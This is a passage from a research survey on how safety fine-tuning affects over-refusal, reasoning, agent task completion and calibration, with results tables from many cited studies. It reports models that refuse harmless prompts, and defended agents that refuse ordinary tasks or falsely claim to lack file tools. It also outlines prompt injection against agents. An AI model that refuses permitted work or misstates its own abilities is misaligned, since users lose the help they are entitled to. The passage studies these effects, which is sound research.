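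Safety levelled off very early. In five runs trained only on refusals, the unsafe share varied by an average of about half a percentage point across all the epochs tested. XSTest results also levelled off, with two runs of the same configuration but different random seeds averaging 70% at epoch 12, close to the 74% at epoch 4. On the test of paired political prompts, however, refusal of the harmless prompts rose in one series of runs from 33% at epoch 4 to 49% later. These runs used a different training set from the one that produced the 74%, so they show that over-refusal near the boundary can keep growing after epoch 4, but not that it did so in the strongest configuration. The first checkpoint also came after thousands of updates, so the study can't show whether much less training would have given most of the safety with less over-refusal.

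Adding harmless prompts to the training greatly reduced over-refusal but also removed most of the safety gain on general harmful prompts. One version added about 5,000 harmless requests and kept the model's output on them close to the original model's. At epoch 12, the model refused only 3% of XSTest's harmless prompts and still refused 76% of harmful political requests. But it gave unsafe answers to 20.6% of the general harmful prompts, not far below the 26.3% before any training. The broad safety gain from training on political refusals had largely come from a general readiness to refuse.

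*DataRx* reports a similar trade-off in three models, where better safety generally came with more over-refusal. Increasing the share of one safety dataset, BeaverTails, made the models less safe, which suggests that poor safety data can do harm without the usual gain in safety.

### A curve that changes direction

The controlled experiment in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* had six training runs, all using the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers. The share of general data in the mix varied across the runs from 10% to 60%, in steps of ten percentage points.

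| General data in the mix | Harmful prompts refused (of 16) | Harmless prompts refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 (32.4%) |
| 40% | 15 | 3 (8.8%) |
| 50% | 14 | 2 (5.9%) |
| 60% | 15 | 4 (11.8%) |

Over-refusal fell steadily up to 50% and then doubled at 60%, but only from two prompts to four. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 19% for the 50% run and from about 5% to 27% for the 60% run. Each point also had only one run, so the random variation between training runs is unknown. The researchers accept that the upturn could be noise, although it appeared in both groups of harmless prompts. The overall fall from eleven refusals to two is much harder to explain by chance.

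The number of refusals in the training mix does not explain this fall in over-refusal, because that number never changed. The mix grew from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500, so the models with the lowest over-refusal had trained on roughly twice as much data as the model with the highest. As the mix grew, the share of refusals fell from about 76% to 34%. The balance between refusing and answering seems to affect over-refusal more than the total amount of either.

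### Better judgement or more refusal?

Suppose training raises a model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 70% to 92%. The model may have become better at recognising harm, or it may now refuse more of everything. Telling which happened requires also measuring the over-refusal rate, which is how often the model refuses harmless prompts. That rate isn't enough on its own either, because a model that never refuses anything would score perfectly.

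Signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying yes-or-no judgements, separates the two by combining both rates. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusals:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of harmful prompts refused, $F$ is the share of harmless prompts refused, and $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Discriminability, $d'$, is higher when the model separates harmful from harmless prompts more reliably. The criterion, $c$, is lower when the model is more inclined to refuse prompts of either kind.

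*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* reports both rates at successive checkpoints, using 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts. The table shows the results of the formulas for Qwen2.5-7B during training on refusals alone, with 32 examples per step.

| Step | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 8.2% | 1.92 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 74.2% | 9.4% | 1.97 | 0.33 |
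| 10 | 92.0% | 18.4% | 2.31 | −0.25 |
| 15 | 98.0% | 38.6% | 2.34 | −0.88 |
| 20 | 99.7% | 65.6% | 2.35 | −1.57 |
| 30 | 99.8% | 85.4% | 1.82 | −1.97 |

In the first ten steps, the model became better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Over the next ten, its discriminability barely changed, but it became more likely to refuse both kinds. The apparent drop in discriminability at step 30 is unreliable because the value depends on the two or three harmful prompts that the model still didn't refuse. By step 100, the model refused 94.9% of harmless prompts.

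Three other models in the study gained almost nothing from training on refusals alone. After five steps, ALLaM's refusal of harmful prompts rose from 86.0% to 92.3%, and its refusal of harmless ones rose from 19.3% to 30.0%. Its $d'$ was 1.95 before and after. Llama-3-8B and Fanar showed the same pattern. The learning rate was still rising to its full value during the first five steps, which may partly explain why all three models were refusing almost every harmless prompt by step 10.

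Mixing in harmless examples improved ALLaM's discriminability itself. With its best mixture, which contained 5% refusals, ALLaM also refused 92.3% of harmful prompts but only 16.5% of harmless ones, which gives a $d'$ of 2.40. This comparison somewhat overstates the mixture's advantage, since the researchers picked it from several candidates by its score on the same test. With its best mixture, Qwen2.5-7B refused 92.4% of harmful and 18.6% of harmless prompts, which was no better than after ten steps of training on refusals alone. Stopping early was therefore enough for Qwen2.5-7B but clearly not for ALLaM.

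When refusals made up 30% of the training mix, ALLaM's over-refusal rate fell from 39.9% at step 50 to 19.5% at step 200, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 26.1% to 39.8% over the same steps, then dropped to 32.6% by the end of training. Fanar started with an unusually high over-refusal rate of 28.8%, and every mixture of refusals and harmless examples tested cut it by about half or more while also raising refusal of harmful prompts. The mixtures differed in number of examples and training time, so these results don't isolate the effect of the refusal share.

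Preference training with DPO after this stage mostly shifted the criterion. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal of harmless prompts from 18.6% to 13.7% and raised Llama's from 22.0% to 31.3%. In each model, refusal of harmful prompts moved in the same direction as refusal of harmless ones, and $d'$ hardly changed. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents hold back from actions they shouldn't take, finds both criterion shifts and gains in $d'$ between generations of commercial models. A newer DeepSeek model was more inclined to act than its predecessor but about as good at judging when to act, with a $d'$ of 1.32 compared with 1.27. GPT-5.5 was better at judging this than GPT-5.4, with a $d'$ of 1.78 compared with 1.37.

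### Why refusal spreads to harmless prompts

A model's answers to all prompts depend on the same weights, so training on one prompt also changes its answers to others. Lu and colleagues use this fact to explain over-refusal. For one small update on prompt $x$ with target answer $y$, the change in the log-probabilities of the possible answers to another prompt $x'$ is approximately:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

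The calculation goes from right to left:

1. $G$ measures how far the model's current output for $x$ is from the target. If the model rarely refuses a harmful prompt, $G$ is large. Once it almost always refuses, $G$ is close to zero.
2. $K$, the kernel, measures how strongly the two prompts are linked. It compares the weight changes that would alter the output for $x$ with those that would alter the output for $x'$. If they are much the same, an update for one prompt also moves the other.
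3. $A$ converts the resulting change in the model's raw scores for $x'$ into a change in log-probabilities.
4. $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first token of the reply, where the model usually commits itself to refusing or answering.

A toy example shows how the effect builds up. Suppose a model has a refusal score $s$ for each prompt and refuses with probability $\sigma(s)$. It is trained repeatedly to refuse "How do I kill my neighbour?" Each step raises every prompt's score by $k\,(1-p)$, where $k$ is that prompt's similarity to the training prompt and $p$ is the current probability of refusing the training prompt. Assume $k$ is 1 for the training prompt, 0.7 for "How do I kill a Python process?" and 0.1 for "How do hurricanes form?" All three scores start at −3.

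| Step | Neighbour | Python process | Hurricanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 8.8% | 5.2% |
| 11 | 87.7% | 61.7% | 7.6% |
| 60 | 98.2% | 87.1% | 9.1% |

Between steps 11 and 60, refusal of the harmful prompt rises by only 10 percentage points, because it has little room left to grow, while refusal of the similar harmless prompt rises by 25 points. Similarly, in Kim and Kim's results, over-refusal keeps rising after safety appears to have levelled off. The updates shrink as $p$ approaches 1, so over-refusal eventually levels off too, as it did on XSTest in the political study.

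To test the explanation, Lu and colleagues estimated the kernel for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look harmful and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between the harmful and harmful-looking prompts started high and stayed about the same throughout safety training, so ordinary training did not separate them. They also tracked the total probability that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave to a list of refusal phrases. For an ordinary question about hurricanes, this probability reached about 10% early in training, even though the model's general ability and response quality held up. A test of only the model's most likely reply would miss that change.

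Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, provide more direct evidence that models refuse harmless requests more often when those requests resemble the harmful prompts used in training. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt, so that a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet became a question about opening one legally. Further rewrites moved gradually away from the original wording. After safety training, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 71.4% of the closest harmless versions and 45.4% of the most distant, up from less than 4% of each before training.

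Safety training can also make a model refuse prompts that don't resemble harmful ones. In the same study, a model trained with about 22,000 general instructions as the harmless data refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, up from none before the training. When refusals make up most of the training data, or are given most of the weight, a model can reduce its loss by refusing every request, and the training examples with harmful prompts do nothing to discourage this.

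On this account, harmless examples should work best when they resemble the harmful ones, because they then train the model to answer the kinds of prompts it would otherwise start refusing. Xue and colleagues replaced the 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless prompts derived from the harmful training data. Refusal of mathematics problems fell to 1.0%, and refusal of ordinary user requests fell from 57.2% to 21.1%. Attack success rose from at most 1.4% to between 2.1% and 8.0%, depending on the test.

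*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* found the same with jailbreak-like prompts. Training a 3-billion-parameter model only on harmful ones raised its refusal of harmless prompts written in the same style from 14–22% to 90–94%, and its refusal of plain harmless prompts from 5% to 44–55%. Alternating the harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless ones in the same style lowered these rates to 52–72% and 14–19%, but attack success on the main jailbreak test rose by 2 to 6 percentage points.

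### Separating the prompts before safety training

Lu and colleagues tried to reduce the similarity itself. Their method, contrastive refinement, adds a short training stage before safety fine-tuning. Using 500 harmful prompts and XSTest's 250 harmless ones, it adjusts only the model's early and middle layers so that internal representations become more alike within each group and less alike between groups. The researchers prove that this lowers an upper bound on the kernel similarity, under assumptions that include an approximately linear relationship between activations and gradients. In their measurements, the similarity fell substantially.

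In the toy example, lowering the Python question's similarity from 0.7 to 0.3 would cut its refusal rate after 60 steps from 87.1% to 29.0%, with no change to the safety training.

The real experiment also left the safety training unchanged, at 1,000 refusals mixed with 20,000 general instructions. Since XSTest's prompts were used in the refinement stage, the fair test is OR-Bench, where compliance with harmless prompts rose from 34% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 85% for Llama-3-8B. The share of safe replies to harmful prompts fell by one percentage point for Qwen and two for Llama. Adding the same 250 XSTest prompts to ordinary safety fine-tuning raised Qwen's OR-Bench compliance only to 53% and left Llama's at 59%.

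The refinement stage sharply reduced over-refusal, but it also weakened abilities that an over-refusal test doesn't measure. Llama's accuracy fell from 56% to 51% on a set of difficult science questions and from 45% to 39% on another science test. When a language-model judge compared answer quality, it preferred the refined model's replies to those of the unrefined model 46% of the time.

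## Does more safety training reduce reasoning, knowledge and the ability to act as an agent?

Safety fine-tuning can badly damage a model's performance on mathematics, science and multi-step tasks. The loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly 40 percentage points, and it depends on the data and method as well as the amount of training. Most studies compare a model only before and after one fixed amount of safety training, so they can't show how the damage grows with more training.

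### The Safety Tax experiments

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured what a reasoning model loses through safety training. They used three public models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. Their developers had made all three by training the same chat model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, to reason. Huang and colleagues then safety-trained the models with five epochs of supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

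The study compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every harmful request has the same short chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the refusal follows a long chain of thought written for that request.

The table shows the results for s1.1-32B. AIME24 has 30 competition mathematics problems, MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. The harmful score is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

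| Stage of training | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal instead | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable and much less safe. Safety training with DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse on every benchmark than before reasoning training. Using SafeChain instead lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and roughly halved the harmful score.

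In the other two models, DirectRefusal lowered GPQA accuracy by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by only one point, but reduced its harmful score only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost eight points after SafeChain training, and its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so the lost accuracy is not simply a trade-off for greater safety.

These before-and-after comparisons each use only one amount of training, so they can't show the effect of adding more. Comparing the two datasets doesn't isolate that effect either. Both runs used 1,000 examples and five epochs, but SafeChain's examples are much longer. Training on them took 1.47 times as long, yet did less damage. The datasets also teach different ways of thinking and produced very different levels of safety. A fairer comparison would train on each dataset until the model reached the same harmful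 score, then measure the accuracy lost.

Another group found a similar loss in *RAJ-PGA* (2025). Training on DirectRefusal cut a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from over 95% to about 60%. Training on the paper's own safety data largely preserved that accuracy.

### What happens as the number of examples grows

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, on 100, 300 or 600 DirectRefusal examples. Reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600, and the model's answers to mathematics problems became less and less like the original model's.

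This is direct evidence that a side effect can grow with the amount of safety training. The exact figures are less certain, because a second experiment that also used 600 unmodified examples gave an accuracy of 29.0%, which differs from the first result by about 13 points. That difference is still much smaller than the 40-point fall.

Ten examples were enough for most of the safety gain. Before safety training, s1.1-7B replied safely to an average of 38.3% of the prompts in three safety tests. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised this to 89.3%, and 1,000 raised it to 99.5%. With the STAR-1 dataset, ten examples raised it to 98.2%, and all 1,000 raised it to 98.4%.

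These results seem to favour a very small dose of safety training, although Xie and colleagues reported only safety and over-refusal for the ten-example models, not reasoning. Even ten examples greatly increased over-refusal, with no clear improvement over the larger sets. The original model answered all of XSTest's harmless prompts. After DirectRefusal training, it answered 51.8% with ten examples and 49.8% with 1,000. After STAR-1 training, it answered 30.2% with ten examples and 49.2% with the full set.

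### Rewriting the safety data

Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage came from training the model on text unlike its own. In their remedy, distribution-grounded refinement, the model rewrites the reasoning and refusals in its own words before being trained on them. If a rewrite is too long or comments on the task instead of doing it, a filter rejects it and keeps the original text.

Tests of the method used about 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The third, R1-ACT, trains the model to assess whether a request is harmful before answering. Reasoning accuracy is the average accuracy on four benchmarks.

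| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe replies, original text | Safe replies, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting cut the safety tax from 39.3 to 9.1 points for DirectRefusal, but only from 17.1 to 13.7 points for STAR-1. Unfamiliar text therefore seems to explain most of the damage from DirectRefusal but little of that from STAR-1. DirectRefusal lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data and to 60.1% with the rewritten data.

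The researchers also kept the number of examples at 600 and varied the share that was rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. Changing the wording made about as much difference as cutting the number of examples from 600 to 100.

Some of the measured loss may come from refusals rather than weaker reasoning. Benchmarks count "I should not answer this question" as wrong even if the model could have solved the problem. The trained models often repeated stock phrases from the safety data, which Xie and colleagues say is why the models' answers to mathematics problems shared so few words with the original model's. One safety-trained model, described in the previous section, refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems.

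In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) kept the DirectRefusal data unchanged and restricted how training could alter the weights. They tested the models after every epoch, so the duration of training varied. The restricted training made three models about as safe as full training did and kept their reasoning close to its original level.

### Protecting reasoning during safety training

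Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to remove the cost with a different training method. They define the safety tax as:

$$T = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr)$$

Here $J$ is average performance on harmless reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ is the model before safety training and $\theta$ is the model afterwards. The tax is zero if performance stays the same or improves.

Their method, SAVeR², begins with a short round of supervised fine-tuning and continues with reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety and reasoning problems. Each update has a safety gradient, $g_s$, and a reasoning gradient, $g_r$, which show how to change the weights to improve each objective. If their inner product is negative, the safety update makes reasoning worse. This is gradient conflict, and SAVeR² corrects the safety gradient to avoid it:

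$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

When the reasoning gradient $g_r$ and the safety gradient $g_s$ don't conflict, the correction is zero. If $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-1, 2)$, they conflict, because their inner product is −1. The correction then removes the part of $g_s$ that opposes reasoning, which leaves $(0, 2)$.

The table compares three DeepSeek models before and after this training. General ability is the average of five benchmarks covering mathematics, coding and knowledge.

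| Model size | Safety, before | Safety, after | General ability, before | General ability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.0% | 82.7% | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| 7B | 44.0% | 92.8% | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| 14B | 65.8% | 94.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

Only the 7B model's average score fell after safety training, by less than one point. Some scores on individual tests fell further. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, and the 14B model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.7% to 64.6%. The method also lowered the MMLU score of a model with 671 billion parameters from 86.6% to 85.3%.

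Such losses are mathematically possible, because the correction prevents them only to a first approximation, and only on the kinds of reasoning included in training. The models also practised reasoning problems while they learned safety, so a stable score could combine a loss from the safety training with a gain from the practice. A control with the same reasoning practice but no safety training would separate the two effects. Removing the method's protections for reasoning lowered MATH500 accuracy by about 2.5 points and LiveCodeBench by 1.2, so the protections account for only part of the result.

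The 7B model also refused more harmless requests, even though its training included harmless examples. Its average refusal rate on three over-refusal tests rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, a side effect that the ability benchmarks didn't show. Sun and colleagues compared models only before and after training and did not vary the amount of training.

Their results also show that training on the same dataset can reduce ability by very different amounts. Training on STAR-1 lowered the 7B model's average ability by 4.0 points, while Xie and colleagues measured a drop of 17.1 points on s1.1-7B. The two groups used different models and benchmarks, so a safety tax measured in one setting may not apply in another.

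Other work also suggests that a large loss is avoidable. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding alignment data during pre-training had only a marginal effect on general ability. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) predicted the loss from conflicts between safety and usefulness in particular attention heads, so training might avoid some of it by leaving those heads unchanged. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall as the other rises.

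### Agents trained to resist attacks

An agent reads files, web pages and messages while it works, and an attacker can hide instructions in them, which is called prompt injection. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested how training agents to resist prompt injection affects them. They gave models 97 ordinary tasks, such as finding a document or transferring money, with at most ten steps for each.

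The tests covered three defences. StruQ uses demonstrations in which special markers separate trusted instructions from outside data. SecAlign uses DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. Meta SecAlign is Meta's version of SecAlign.

| Model | Defence | Failed at the first step | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 3.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% |
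| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% |

In the paper's main result, defended models failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with about 3% for the base models. At that point the agent had not read any outside content, so it can't have been reacting to a suspected attack. The StruQ models mostly produced commands that the software couldn't read, while the SecAlign models refused. One SecAlign model was asked to find a quarterly report and replied that it could not access files, even though it had file tools.

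First-step failures poorly predict how many tasks a model will complete. Llama-3-8B with StruQ failed at the first step on 77% of tasks but completed 80% of all tasks, so it must have recovered from about three-quarters of its failed starts. Mistral-7B with SecAlign started correctly on more than half the tasks but completed only 1%. After a refusal, the software asked the model to try again, and the model usually kept refusing until it ran out of steps.

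Meta SecAlign caused almost no measured loss, so training against prompt injection doesn't have to ruin an agent. The comparison is imperfect because the table has no results for an undefended Llama-3.1-8B. Li and Zhao tested each defence in only one fixed form, so we can't tell from their results whether less of the same training would have preserved the agents' abilities.

### Can more safety training make an agent less safe?

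In a second paper, *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) claim that safety training is "non-monotone", meaning that it can leave a model less safe than it was before. If so, more safety training could make a model both less capable and less safe.

*The Autonomy Tax* reports that undefended Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% of 289 adversarial prompts, while the version defended with StruQ refused 37.4% and the version defended with SecAlign refused 26.7%. The StruQ version also refused 70.5% of harmless technical text and the SecAlign version 24.6%, while the undefended model refused none.

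These figures greatly overstate the fall in safety because of how Li and Zhao chose the 289 prompts. They picked 160 because base models had refused them and defended models had not, and the other 129 because those prompts got past several defences. A set built from the defences' failures will make the defences look bad even if they stop most attacks. The paper describes the set as a way to study types of failure, not to estimate overall performance. The second paper uses the same set to support its claim that a defended agent carries out 78% of disguised requests to delete an account.

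A fairer test used 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts that the researchers had not selected in this way. Undefended Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.6% of the attacks. The Meta SecAlign defence lowered this rate by 11.6 points, to 68.0%, when the attacks arrived as ordinary user messages, but left it unchanged when the researchers marked them as untrusted input, as Meta intended.

The evidence indicates that a defence can make a model worse at refusing some attacks. It doesn't show that safety first rises and then falls as training increases, because these experiments compare only a base model with a finished one. Showing that would require comparing at least three amounts of the same training. The *DataRx* result described earlier comes closer, but it probably reflects poor data, so it is more a reason to choose safety data carefully than to use little of it.

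Li and Zhao also give an argument that doesn't depend on these numbers. Whether deleting an account is harmful depends on what the user has authorised, and the model may not have that information. More refusal training can't fix failures caused by missing information, so Li and Zhao recommend that a separate program check each action against the user's permissions. The argument is weaker where developers can state those permissions in the prompt.

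### Lost knowledge and withheld knowledge

A model that stops giving correct answers may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but not use it. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart. They asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the models' answers with residents' answers. Of the 864 questions, 29 covered topics that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence and religious tolerance.

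The clearest example is OLMo-32B, whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. The accuracy score below is 1 when the model's answer matches a country's average response and 0 when it is as far from it as possible.

| Stage | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy of given answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

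Refusals almost quadrupled, while the answers the model did give became no less accurate. This alone doesn't prove that the knowledge survived, since the model could have started refusing the questions it would have got wrong. Zahraei and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities the models gave to each possible answer when they refused. Across the models, these hidden answers scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave openly. Zahraei and colleagues use the term "alignment veto" for cases where the model has a reasonable answer but a learned tendency to refuse blocks it.

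They also adjusted a refusal direction inside a model, which moved its refusal rate from 0% to 100%. When they removed the direction, the model output the answer that its hidden probabilities had favoured. This is good evidence that the refusals were suppressing at least some of the model's knowledge.

The result has a narrow scope. On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the average advantage of the hidden answers disappeared. The study also compares whole stages of post-training, not different amounts of safety training. Because it uses survey answers, it can't show whether long mathematical reasoning survives in the same way.

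### The order of training

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, kept the training data the same and changed its order. One dataset taught models to refuse questions they couldn't answer, such as questions about people who don't exist. The other taught them to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones that look similar. The researchers trained three models on the two datasets in each order, and on a mix of both.

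The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge. The accuracy of given answers is calculated from the paper's figures for correct and incorrect answers.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA refused | Accuracy of given TriviaQA answers | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 65.5% | 17.2% | 76.1% | 26.4% |
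| Knowledge only | 65.5% | 42.3% | 39.7% | 85.5% | 59.6% |
| Safety only | 57.4% | 50.3% | 32.3% | 71.6% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8% | 66.6% | 30.5% | 82.7% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6% | 35.3% | 49.5% | 83.5% | 74.8% |
| Both mixed together | 55.4% | 52.3% | 47.9% | 72.7% | 16.0% |

The model kept nearly all its general ability when knowledge training came first, but lost 16 points on MMLU and 30 on GSM8K when safety training came first. The other two models showed a smaller effect in the same direction, scoring about nine points higher on MMLU when knowledge training came first. Both orders used the same data, so the number of examples can't explain the difference.

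On TriviaQA, much of the loss again seems to come from refusals rather than missing knowledge. The model that had safety training first refused many more questions than the one that had it second, but the two were about equally accurate on the questions they answered.

Son and colleagues suggest that starting with safety training makes a model broadly reluctant to answer before it can learn to refuse selectively. The single-dataset runs suggest a simpler explanation, that the last dataset has the most influence. Knowledge training alone cut the GSM8K score from 65.5% to 42.3% and more than doubled over-refusal. Further training on the safety dataset restored the score to 66.6%, perhaps because that dataset includes harmless requests with normal answers.

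Lost abilities may not recover. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) varied the strength of DPO in three 7-billion-parameter models and found that overly strong training caused a loss of abilities that did not recover in its experiments. The study concerns preference training in general, not safety training, and tested only a small set of abilities. But it gives developers a reason to keep earlier versions of a model instead of counting on later training to undo a mistake.

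## Does more safety training make models overconfident?

Post-training as a whole usually makes language models overconfident, and some kinds worsen the problem the longer they run. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies only the safety data and measures confidence, so it is unknown how much safety training contributes.

### How to measure overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

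$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are their accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 36 of them right, which is 60%. It gives the other 40 with 70% confidence and gets 28 right, which is 70%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.35 for the 95% group and zero for the 70% group, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21.

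A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. The model in the example is right 64% of the time. If it gave every answer 64% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help anyone find the wrong answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes this weakness and warns that ECE also depends on the choice of bins. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model whose confidence carries no information scores 0.5.

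On multiple-choice tests, a model's confidence usually means the probability it gives its chosen answer letter, divided by the total probability it gives all the answer letters. A model can also state its confidence in words, and the two measures can disagree. Most of the experiments below use probabilities.

### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) documented how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer, affected the model's calibration. Few developers have published similar results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine more recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This supports the claim that ordinary tests miss some side effects, since a developer who ran only the tests in those reports would not notice a loss of calibration.

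The loss of calibration can be very large. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult ten-option test, the ECE of Gemma-3-12B rose from 0.02 to 0.53, while its accuracy fell only from 42.4% to 39.8%. All seven Gemma and Qwen models in the main comparison had an ECE of 0.07 or below before instruction tuning and 0.33 or above after it. On the science test GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy.

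In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models roughly 22,000 factual questions. The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors (wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence) as the base models.

Part of that increase comes from the usual chat formatting of the prompt. When the researchers asked three tuned models the same questions without it, about 51% of the increase in confident errors remained in Mistral-7B, 34% in Qwen3-8B and 15% in LLaMA-3-8B. The paper attributes most of the increase to changes in the weights, but by these figures that is true only for Mistral-7B, and only barely.

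*Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (2024) found that alignment tuning's apparent harm to calibration varied with the model, the task and the method of measurement. Under the strictest method, calibration got worse in every model on every task.

### Calibration along the path from base to tuned model

Hu and colleagues also blended the weights of each base model with those of its tuned version. They propose this merging as a remedy for overconfidence, but it also provides a continuous measure of dose. As in the interpolation experiment by Jain and colleagues, a coefficient $\lambda$ sets the position between the two models, with 0 for the base model and 1 for the tuned one.

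The table shows the results for Gemma-3-12B. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. ToxiGen tests for hateful content, and a higher score means a safer model.

| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2% |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 35.5% | 43.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3% |
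| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 54.6% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2% |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4% |

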